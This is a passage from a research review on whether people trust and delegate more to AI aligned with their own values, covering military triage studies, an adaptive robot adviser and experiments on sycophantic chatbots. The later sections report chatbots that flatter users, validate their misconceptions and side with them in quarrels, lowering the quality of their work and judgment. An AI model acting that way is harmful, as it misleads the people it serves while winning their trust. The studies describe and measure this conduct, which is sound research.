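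In the experiments by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not know whether a human or an AI had made the decisions. This kept their opinions about AI out of their ratings, but medics might choose differently if they knew from the start that they were handing patients to a machine. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that the laboratory tried out the programme's methods in October 2025 and likewise did not tell participants about the AI until after the exercise. The announcement gives no results.

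### What the military medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Air National Guard and the Army, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was r = .22 when the AI was aligned on one attribute (p = .002) and r = .23 when it was aligned on several (p < .001). Each person contributed three or four ratings. When forced to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline AI, participants picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

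A correlation of .22 between alignment and trust is compatible with a large majority choosing the aligned AI. Squaring .22 gives about .05, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest may come partly from differences in how trusting people are and how they use the rating scale. A forced choice hides these differences because it records only which AI each person prefers, not by how much. Suppose three medics rate the baseline AI 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and the aligned AI 2.75, 4.75 and 6.75. Alignment accounts for only 5% of the variation in these six ratings, because the medics differ from each other much more than the two AIs do, but all three medics would choose the aligned AI.

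McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75, meaning that the odds of preferring the aligned AI multiply by 2.75 for each one-unit rise in alignment. This is a different measure from the 85% of choices that favored the aligned AI, which corresponds to odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7. Whether 2.75 is a large effect depends on the unit, which could be a typical difference between participants or the whole distance from no match to a perfect one.

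The medics had to pick one of the two AIs and could not keep the decision for themselves, so the 85% also doesn't mean that they would delegate 85% of their decisions. Participants in Park and colleagues' study could refuse, and they often turned down every AI. Preference between AIs is easy to confuse with willingness to delegate. In one account, Kitware gives the programme's goal as raising the preference for aligned over baseline AIs from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) uses the same figures for the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI.

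The study also leaves unclear why participants avoided the baseline AI. McVay and colleagues report that the gap in alignment between the aligned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. The baseline AI may therefore have decided differently from almost every medic. If so, participants may have wanted an AI that decides like a medic, whether or not it decides like them. Offering each participant a choice between an AI aligned to them and one aligned to a colleague would distinguish this from a preference for an AI that decides as they do. The trust ratings come closer to this test because they include a misaligned AI, and the association between alignment and trust is modest.

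Other experiments in the programme had less success. Cohn and colleagues studied two different attributes, the priority people give to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life. Among 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added injury severity scores and changed how they estimated people's profiles. In the next experiment, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. Alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes only after the researchers rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger reference group.

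Revising a measure after a disappointing result is normal, but trying several scoring methods will sometimes produce an association by chance, so the rescored result needs to be confirmed with new participants. The study by McVay and colleagues provides some confirmation, though for other attributes.

The early failures may also have come from poor measurement. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 questions, but they used about 12 per attribute in the first experiment and six per scenario in the next. Noisy measures weaken correlations, so if the same problem affected the study by McVay and colleagues, the true correlation could be stronger than the .22 they found. If half of the variation in their alignment scores and 20% of the variation in their trust ratings were noise, the correlation without noise would be .22 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ .35, which corresponds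 to 12% of the variation in trust.

Two other publications from the same circle of researchers support the finding. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), is a four-page conference paper presenting the approach. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, by Summerville, de Visser and others (2025), is a journal article published later that year. According to the summary in *Position*, by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), the article found that both crowdsourced participants and military triage experts were more likely to trust and delegate to AIs that they perceived as making medical decisions the way they would. It is useful to have the same pattern in laypeople and experts, but this result, like that of the hostage study, concerns perceived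 similarity.

### Whether alignment was randomly assigned

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study for the programme with 263 civilians without medical or triage training. Participants made a choice in each of four triage scenarios. They also saw what a simulated decision-maker had done in a matching scenario, with a similar dilemma but different details, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The decision-maker counted as aligned if it had made the same choice as the participant. One group saw explanations of its choices, a second could open them with a button, and a third received none.

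Alignment was associated with higher trust, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (p = .02). If half of the ratings for a misaligned decision-maker were "agree" or higher, that odds ratio would mean 65% were for an aligned one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The survey also asked whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own. If the trust score included those answers, they would produce part of the association by themselves.

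Participants who received no explanations tended to give lower trust ratings than those who could open them with a button (odds ratio 0.64), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .10). Smith and colleagues nevertheless count it as support for their hypothesis that explanations raise trust. They also conclude that explanations helped most when the participant and the decision-maker agreed, but their regression estimates a larger effect when the two disagreed. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when they disagreed and by 0.64 × 1.41 = 0.90 when they agreed. The difference between these figures is not significant either (p = .36), so the study doesn't establish whether agreement changes the effect of explanations.

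Smith and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not alignment directly. They varied which option the decision-maker took, and this counted as aligned if it matched the participant's own choice. This can distort the comparison when one option is more popular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 participants would treat patient A and 20 would treat patient B. Whatever they chose themselves, all 100 rate their trust in a decision-maker at 4 if it treats A and 3 if it treats B. Agreement then has no effect on anyone's trust. Yet trust averages 3.8 when the decision-maker agrees with the participant and 3.2 when it disagrees, because most agreements involve treating patient A and most disagreements involve treating patient B.

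To rule this out, researchers can compare people who saw the same decision but had made different choices themselves. The regression by Smith and colleagues controlled for differences between participants and between scenarios, but not for which option the decision-maker chose.

The military study may have a similar problem. If most medics think it wrong to favour their own unit, for most of them the misaligned AI will be the one that favours it. Keswani and colleagues describe research by Borders and colleagues in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they would, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured the in-group. They may have considered favouritism unacceptable in anyone. A stricter test would check whether medics who favour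 their own unit prefer an AI that does the same.

### What counts as a benefit when no answer is right

All these results concern what people are willing to do. Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could save lives by allowing larger groups of casualties to be treated more quickly. But a medic's agreement to delegate does not show that anyone would be treated faster, and if no answer is right, researchers cannot judge whether delegating helped by counting correct decisions. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, consider it essential to evaluate whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted". The programme's results on trust and delegation address only whether the systems are more trusted.

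Researchers in the programme reply that matching the decision-maker is itself the goal. If experts can reasonably disagree, no outside standard can settle what the AI should do, so it best serves the person it stands in for by deciding as that person would have. Smith and colleagues therefore call it critical that the AI is aligned to the decisions of a specific human. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans about AI for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. More than 25% called it essential that the AI decide as they themselves would with enough time and information, and another 25% called it very desirable.

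This is a reasonable answer for someone who delegates because they can't make every decision themselves. A medic who is busy with one casualty benefits if an AI sorts the others by the medic's priorities, even if nobody can prove those priorities right. But if the goal is for the AI to decide as the medic would have, the relevant evidence is how often it does. Trust ratings can't replace that evidence, because a medic's trust in the AI may not match how closely it follows the medic's judgment.

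Matching the medic's decisions does not improve on them either, just as perfect alignment alone brought Alice no gain in the box example from Herrmann and colleagues. Any gain has to come from something else, such as speed, information or the ability to be where the medic is not. Researchers can measure these gains even in triage, for instance as the time until each patient is treated or the number of patients who survive.

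Even when experts disagree, some decisions are worse than others. Medics may disagree about how to weigh the number of survivors against their quality of life, but a decision that leads to fewer survivors and worse recoveries is worse on both counts. In a simulation, researchers could count how often each AI makes such decisions. By the standard used in the medical imaging comparison, an AI aligned to another respected medic would be as acceptable as the participant's own AI, because both would fall within the range of expert decisions. A participant's preference for one of them is therefore no evidence that it decides better.

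Turek describes the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. Trust is appropriate if the AI deserves it, so we need a way to tell whether it does. If an AI deserves trust just by matching its user, then trusting an aligned AI is appropriate by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

It also matters whether the AI follows the choices a person makes or the ones they would endorse on reflection. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says they value educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. An AI fitted to those choices would repeat a habit that the manager might want to break. Medics' profiles likewise come from their choices in scenarios, and the medics might reject some of those choices if they had more time to reflect.

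Finally, the main consequences of delegating fall on patients rather than on the medic. An AI that shares the medic's preference for their own unit may satisfy the medic while a more seriously injured stranger waits. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, so an AI that serves human goals may sometimes have to reduce their trust in it. If so, making medics more willing to delegate could harm patients unless the AI's decisions are good enough to justify that willingness.

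## Testing whether team performance rises along with trust

Even when people disagree about the right choice, a team's performance can be measured if the researchers know what each person is trying to achieve. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, did so in two experiments with 54 students at the University of Michigan. They adapted an AI to each person's priorities during a task and recorded trust, agreement with the AI's advice and the result of the mission. Their experiments cover more of the steps from alignment to outcomes than any of the studies described so far.

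### Searching a town with an AI adviser

Participants played a video game as a soldier searching 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone scans each building and reports the chance of a threat. The AI then recommends either deploying an armoured robot for protection or going in without it, and the participant decides. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. According to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a companion chapter by the same researchers, participants had 25 minutes for each mission, and 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat.

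Deploying the robot at every building would take up 10 of the 25 minutes, while never deploying it would cost 115 points of health. The researchers asked participants to protect the soldier and finish quickly, and left the balance between the two aims to them. The AI represents that balance by a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

reward = −w × health cost − (1 − w) × time cost

The higher a person's w, the more they care about health relative to time. In the companion chapter's computer simulation of the task, meeting a gunman unprotected carries a health penalty of 10, and deploying the robot carries a time penalty of 10. If the chance of a threat is p, the average weighted penalty is 10wp for going in unprotected and 10(1 − w) for deploying the robot. Deploying the robot is better if w is above 1/(1 + p), which is 0.625 when the chance of a threat is 60%.

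### Inferring a person's weight from their choices

The AI has to work out w from what the participant does. This is hard because someone who follows a recommendation may agree with it or simply trust the AI. The researchers therefore gave the AI a model of trust.

In this model, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve with parameters α and β and an average of α/(α + β). A recommendation succeeds if it gives the participant at least as much reward, by their own weight, as the opposite action would have. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts differ from person to person. For example, using invented numbers, if α is 6 and β is 4, average trust is 0.6. A success that adds 1 to α would raise the average to 7/11, or 0.64, while a failure that adds 2 to β would instead lower it to 6/12, or 0.5.

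The model also predicts behaviour. With probability t, equal to their current trust, participants do what the AI recommends. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and the larger the difference in expected reward, the more likely they are to pick the better action. If q is the probability that they would choose the recommended action on their own, then

probability of following the advice = t + (1 − t)q

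Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses this formula backwards. It searches for the reward function that best explains a set of actions, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for actions that earn a high reward. The AI begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of w. After every choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely the choice would be under that value of w, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its estimate of w is the average of the updated distribution.

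Suppose, for simplicity, that w can only be 0.5 or 0.7 and the AI considers both equally likely, so its estimate is 0.6. The chance of a threat is 60%, and the participant's trust is 0.6. With a weight of 0.6, the average loss is 3.6 for going in unprotected and 4 for deploying the robot, so the AI recommends going in. The participant deploys the robot instead.

| | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
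| Cost of deploying the robot | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average cost of going in unprotected | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chance of deploying when deciding alone | 12% | 77% |
| Chance of rejecting the advice (40% of the row above) | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| Probability of this weight before the choice | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of this weight after the choice | 13% | 87% |

The third row uses the simulation's formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the cost of going in minus the cost of deploying. The last row divides each chance of rejection by the sum of the two. The new estimate of w is 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.7 = 0.67. With that weight, deploying the robot costs 3.3 and going in costs 4.0, so the AI would now recommend the robot for the same level of threat. (The AI in the experiments considered the whole range of weights, and also took into account how its advice would affect trust at later buildings.)

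If the participant had followed the advice to go in, the estimate would have fallen only from 0.60 to 0.58, because a person with this much trust would probably have gone in under either weight. An AI that learns this way therefore learns little when users accept its advice, especially when they trust it highly.

### Three versions of the AI and two starting points

Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the AI, and the researchers balanced the order across participants:

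- The non-learner bases its advice on a fixed weight and assumes that the participant has the same one.
- The non-adaptive learner infers the participant's weight and uses it to predict their trust and behaviour, but still bases its advice on its own fixed weight.
- The adaptive learner infers the participant's weight and bases its advice on it.

All three versions have the same information about threats, so any difference between them can't be due to one AI being better informed. The second version also separates the benefit of understanding the user from the benefit of giving advice that fits the user's priorities.

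The AI started with a different prior in each experiment. In Experiment 1, with 30 students, it had an informed prior based on the choices of the 45 adults in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), who had each searched 100 houses in an earlier version of the game. This prior leaned towards saving health. In Experiment 2, with 24 students, the AI had an uninformed prior, under which every weight was equally likely.

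The prior also set the fixed weight in the versions that did not adapt, according to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an early report on 12 students from the same project. In Experiment 2, these versions therefore gave health and time equal weight, whatever the participant wanted.

### What happened to trust and performance

| Average score | Exp. 1, non-learner | Exp. 1, adaptive learner | Exp. 2, non-learner | Exp. 2, adaptive learner |
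|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65* |
| Choices that agreed with the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6* |
| Intention to rely on the AI (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 3.7* | 2.2 | 3.6* |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the non-learner in the same experiment.

In Experiment 1, adapting to the participant had no detectable effect on trust or agreement. Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner, and Bhat and colleagues suggest that its adjustments may have made it less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the versions on seven measures. With seven independent tests, there is about a 30% chance that at least one comes out significant even if the versions don't differ on any of them.

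In Experiment 2, average trust was more than one standard deviation higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner (d ≈ 1.15). The non-adaptive learner scored 0.45 for trust, almost as low as the non-learner, so inferring people's priorities raised trust little unless the learner also changed its advice. Participants also reported less frustration and a lower workload with the adaptive learner.

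The effect on performance is much less clear. The adaptive learner's teams scored 5.6 points lower than the non-learner's in Experiment 1 and 5.7 points higher in Experiment 2. Neither difference is significant, although samples this small could easily miss a real effect. Since the differences are about the same size and in opposite directions, they don't suggest a benefit overall.

Participants in Experiment 2 nevertheless rated their own performance significantly higher with the adaptive learner. If the researchers had collected only these ratings and not scored the missions, they would have reported a gain in performance. The University of Michigan did announce a gain in its press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), which credits the study with demonstrating that "trust and team performance improve" when a robot adapts. The paper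 reports that the adaptive learner maintained the same objective performance. This is closer to the data, but a non-significant difference is not enough to show that performance was the same.

### Why better-fitting advice may not have improved the results

The companion chapter's explanation is that participants could usually decide without the AI, because they saw the drone's threat estimate and the search times with and without the robot. They made very similar choices with all three versions. The researchers had redesigned the screen after the 2022 experiment, partly to help participants make their own decisions. If people can do the task without advice, better advice can't improve their results much.

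This explanation also changes what the rise in agreement means. A participant who ignored the AI and deployed the robot at the same 24 of the 40 buildings in every mission would agree 40 times with an AI that recommended the robot at exactly those buildings, but only 16 times with one that never recommended it. In Experiment 2, participants agreed with the adaptive learner about seven more times per mission, but this may be mostly because the AI had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. The experiment shows that trust rose, but not that people relied on the AI more.

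An adviser improves decisions by changing some of them. Amin and colleagues therefore propose training an AI to improve the joint result of person and AI, using a model of when people will follow its advice, rather than training it for its own accuracy or its agreement with the user. In the search task, the AI had something to contribute because, unlike the participants, it had prior information about the threats. But its contribution was apparently too small, or too rarely decisive, to show up in the scores.

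The way the researchers scored performance should have favoured the adaptive learner. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time. The score used these stated weights:

performance = stated health weight × % of health left + stated time weight × % of time left

A participant with a health weight of 0.7 who finishes with 60% of their health and 30% of their time left scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51. Someone who cares mainly about speed loses few points for getting shot, so the score rewards an AI for serving the participant's own priorities. It doesn't measure any harm from serving priorities that are bad for the mission. Even with this advantage, the adaptive learner did not produce a clear gain.

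Two things complicate this comparison. First, the adaptive learner fitted its advice to the weights it inferred from people's choices, which may differ from the weights they stated on the slider. Second, participants set the slider again before every mission, so changes of mind add noise. If the participant in the example had set it to 0.8, the same play would have scored 54.

The same weights can also imply different choices in the two formulas. Deploying the robot once uses 1% of the 25 minutes, and meeting a gunman unprotected reduces the soldier's health by 5% if health starts at 100. A person who weights health and time equally should therefore deploy the robot, according to the performance score, whenever the chance of a threat is above 20%. The simulation sets the time and health costs at 10 each, so an AI that counts only those costs and weights them equally would never prefer deploying.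 If the AI in the experiments used similar costs, it could share a participant's weights exactly and still give advice that lowered their score.

### The importance of the starting fit

Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to the individual helps only when a good prior is unavailable. The clearest evidence is that the non-learner earned average trust of 0.73 with the informed prior and 0.42 with the uninformed one. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from differences between two groups at the same university. With the uninformed prior, adapting raised trust to 0.65, which closed most of the gap.

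The non-learner in Experiment 1 was therefore already aligned to the average of similar people, and aligning it further to the individual added no detectable benefit. In Experiment 2, the comparison AI probably suited very few participants. The baseline AI in the study of military medics may have had the same problem. Neither Experiment 1 nor Experiment 2 shows what happens when users have strongly opposed priorities and an AI that suits one of them would mislead another. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that most people in their task lean towards saving health, and that personal adaptation might still help where preferences are more evenly divided.

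The results suggest that developers can replace much of the personalisation with a good default. The non-learner with an informed prior had higher average trust and performance than the adaptive learner that started without one, although the comparison is between different participants.

The simulation in the companion chapter helps explain why the uninformed prior did so badly. With equal weights, the simulation gives a penalty of 5 for deploying the robot and an expected penalty of 5p for going in unprotected, where p is the probability of a threat. The fixed AI therefore favours going in unless a threat is certain. That suited simulated users who cared more about time than health, and they trusted it about as much as an adaptive AI. Users who cared more about health lost trust in it, and lost more as threats became more common.

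Misalignment affects trust more when the task is more dangerous. A mismatch between the user's weight and the AI's made much less difference when 30% of buildings contained a threat than when 70% did. This makes sense, since reckless advice usually turns out fine when there are few gunmen. The experiments with people used only one threat level, a fairly high 57.5%, so the prediction for low-risk tasks remains untested. The chapter also reports a study of 24 people, but its figures are those of Experiment 2, so it is not a third experiment.

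In one simulated case, the AI shared the user's values and still lost their trust. Suppose both give safety a weight of 0.9 and the chance of a threat is 30%. Deploying the robot carries a penalty of 1, while going in unprotected carries an average penalty of 2.7, so the AI is right to recommend the robot. But in 70% of such cases there is no threat, and the user sees only wasted time. The researchers' model counts each of these as a failure because its users judge advice by its outcome, not by whether it was reasonable given the odds. The chapter concludes that complete alignment may not always be best, especially with extremely cautious users.

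These simulations can't show that people trust aligned AI more, because the researchers built the simulated users to gain trust whenever the advice turns out well by their own weights. The simulations only work out the consequences of that assumption. The 2022 experiment suggests that real users vary. Some of its 45 participants adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, some changed it abruptly, and others distrusted the AI throughout.

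Related work gives further reasons to measure trust and performance separately. Guo, Shi and Yang's *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), another simulation study from the Michigan laboratory, found that a robot that starts with little trust can lower the team's performance by insisting on gaining it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues' *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also emphasises that maximising trust alone does not always lead to the best performance.

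Bhat and colleagues have since made the model of the user more realistic. A fixed weight can't account for someone taking more risks when time is running out. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (2025) describes an AI with weights estimated from an online study that change with the situation. It achieved better trust and performance than an AI with constant weights, but only in simulation.

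### Robots that do part of the work

If performance stayed flat because participants could ignore the AI's advice, alignment should affect performance more when the AI takes actions itself. Later experiments support this, although they align the AI to something narrower than values.

Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang had 38 people each play seven games of pursuit with a robot partner (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The robot had either a correct or an incorrect model of the person's attitude to risk. With the incorrect model, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, and participants also considered the robot less trustworthy.

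But Smith and Zhang induced the participants' attitudes to risk by telling some people to expect a likely, large penalty and others an unlikely, small one, and they excluded eight people who didn't behave accordingly. They also compared a correct model with one that was wrong about the person, not with a neutral default. The experiment shows that misjudging a partner damages teamwork, but like Experiment 2, it provides less evidence about how much a closer fit would improve an already reasonable AI.

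*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports a study in which 32 people worked on a painting task with a robot at four levels of adaptation. Adapting the robot's movements to the person significantly reduced a measure of spatial cost, and adapting its timing reduced a measure of temporal cost. With spatial adaptation, participants also rated the team as more fluent and the robot as less in their way. These improvements in joint work came from fitting the robot to a person's movements and pace, but two people with opposite values could need the same adjustments.

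*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing shared goals. People built houses in the game Minecraft with an AI that did not know the design and inferred it from what they built and removed. Participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They also rated the AI as considerably more helpful than one trained by a more standard method, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. The comparison with building alone doesn't separate the benefit of shared goals from the benefit of having any help at all.

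Laidlaw and colleagues compared different assistants in simulations where software took the place of the human builder. The simulated builder needed about 200 actions alone, 158 with the new assistant and 203 with an assistant trained by a common reinforcement learning method. The researchers trained both assistants to complete the builder's design, but only the new one became good at working out what the design was. When an assistant's job is to discover what the user wants, better alignment and greater competence are almost the same thing, so the reduction in actions cannot be attributed to shared goals alone.

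## Checking whether users who trust more are better off

In Bhat and colleagues' search task, trust could rise without a clear gain in performance. Experiments on sycophancy test a more worrying possibility, that trust rises while the user's judgment gets worse. Researchers typically compare a version of an AI that sides with the user with one that questions or corrects them, and record the user's beliefs or work and their opinion of the AI.

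### Siding with the user in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports the largest effects, from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used vignettes, or short written scenarios. Participants imagined being in one of four quarrels taken from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with that person.

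Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the person's behaviour. They then wrote a message to the other party, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

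The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the critical one, in points on a 7-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Vignettes, tone also varied (804 people) | Vignettes, stated source also varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
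| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Performance trust (in the adviser's ability) | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust (in the adviser's integrity) | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

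Every interval excludes zero, although most effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. When writing to the other person, participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases after the critical advice and in 50% after the sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the difference.

### What the comparison leaves out

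These experiments compared an AI that approved of the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, it is hard to tell which of the two AIs changed people's minds.

In the live chat, participants' average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic AI and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. As Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the study does not show how consulting an AI compares with deciding without one. The one-point difference could therefore mean that the sycophantic AI raised people's ratings, that the critical AI lowered them, or both. Likewise, the sycophantic AI may have gained trust, or the critical one may have lost it.

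It is also unclear whether less willingness to apologise is always a worse outcome. For the vignettes, a crowd of strangers had at least judged the behaviour. For the live chat, the researchers had only the participant's account. They also deliberately looked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Some participants were presumably in the right. If the critical AI persuaded those participants to apologise anyway, it served them badly, but this would count as a success in the study. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone made up with the other person.

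*Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter about the study later published in *Science*, accepts that the experiments show a causal link between affirming replies and less willingness to make amends, but adds that questions about method and interpretation remain. The link is secure because the researchers assigned the AI's stance at random. The open question is whether the sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to make amends or the critical AI increased it.

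### Tasks with a checkable result

Outcomes are easier to judge when researchers can check the user's work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. A separate language model inferred the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to validate the student's beliefs, while the other got no such instruction and tended to correct them.

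Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one (p = .003). The 5% is not distinguishable from no improvement. Students relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent, but spent more of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic one.

Students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. So trust stayed about the same even when the advice was much worse, though a sample of 24 could easily miss a modest difference in ratings. Students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they thought the program had improved more with it.

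When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the corrective chatbot's answer as more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic chatbot's 23% of the time. The judge found no significant difference when the question contained no misconception. The sycophantic chatbot apparently gave worse advice because it agreed with the student, so its lower accuracy is part of the effect under study and doesn't spoil the comparison. The harm therefore depends on users revealing a mistaken belief. Bo and colleagues had students write down their hypotheses first because the chatbots behaved much alike in pilot tests when people asked open-ended questions.

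An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how confident they were, and between rounds the AI gave them another example.

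Suppose each set has three numbers, in increasing order and no higher than 20. A participant considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers that rise by 2", which 8 sets fit, and "even numbers", which 120 sets fit. The participant mentions the narrower rule, and the AI replies with 8-10-12. If the AI had picked at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 15 times as likely under the narrower rule (1/8 against 1/120), and the participant should be 94% sure of that rule. But the AI picked the example to fit the guess, so it is no evidence for either rule. If the true rule is "even numbers", a random set that fits it would contradict the narrower rule 14 times out of 15.

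The results partly fit this account. Of the participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence fell by 57 points with random examples and rose by 5 with the ordinary chatbot. Examples chosen to confirm the participant's guess raised confidence by about 10 points, while examples chosen to contradict it lowered confidence by 21. In these last two groups, 8.4% and 14.1% of participants discovered the rule, respectively. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives clearer evidence about confidence than about finding the truth.

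Even the confidence figures need some caution, because 16% of the group with random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group with confirming examples. The experiment also reports participants' confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the AI, so it shows how agreement could damage judgment but not whether misled participants also trusted the AI more.

### Political opinions and everyday emails

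*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, most of them about political issues such as gun control or abortion. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

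These experiments had a comparison that the quarrel experiments lacked. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that a control group talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The first two experiments also included a chatbot without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann report that such standard models had no effect on attitudes, so the findings apply to chatbots that researchers had told to agree or disagree.

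The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot offered from the validation it gave. The more extreme attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. If so, how much users like an AI is a poor measure of how strongly it is shaping their opinions. These users are not necessarily worse off, since a more extreme opinion may not be mistaken, but the inflated self-ratings are harder to defend.

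Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary AI, which helps show where the difference in trust comes from. They gave one language model four personas: an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a baseline with no special instructions, and two that were mildly and strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was still right at the end on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic persona.

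In the first study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one persona. They rated the objective persona 0.52 points less trustworthy than the baseline on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78), and also less respectful and less satisfying to talk to. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. People seem to have penalised the AI for questioning them rather than rewarded it for extra flattery. One possible reason that more sycophancy didn't raise trust significantly is that the baseline already took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral AI would do so half the time.

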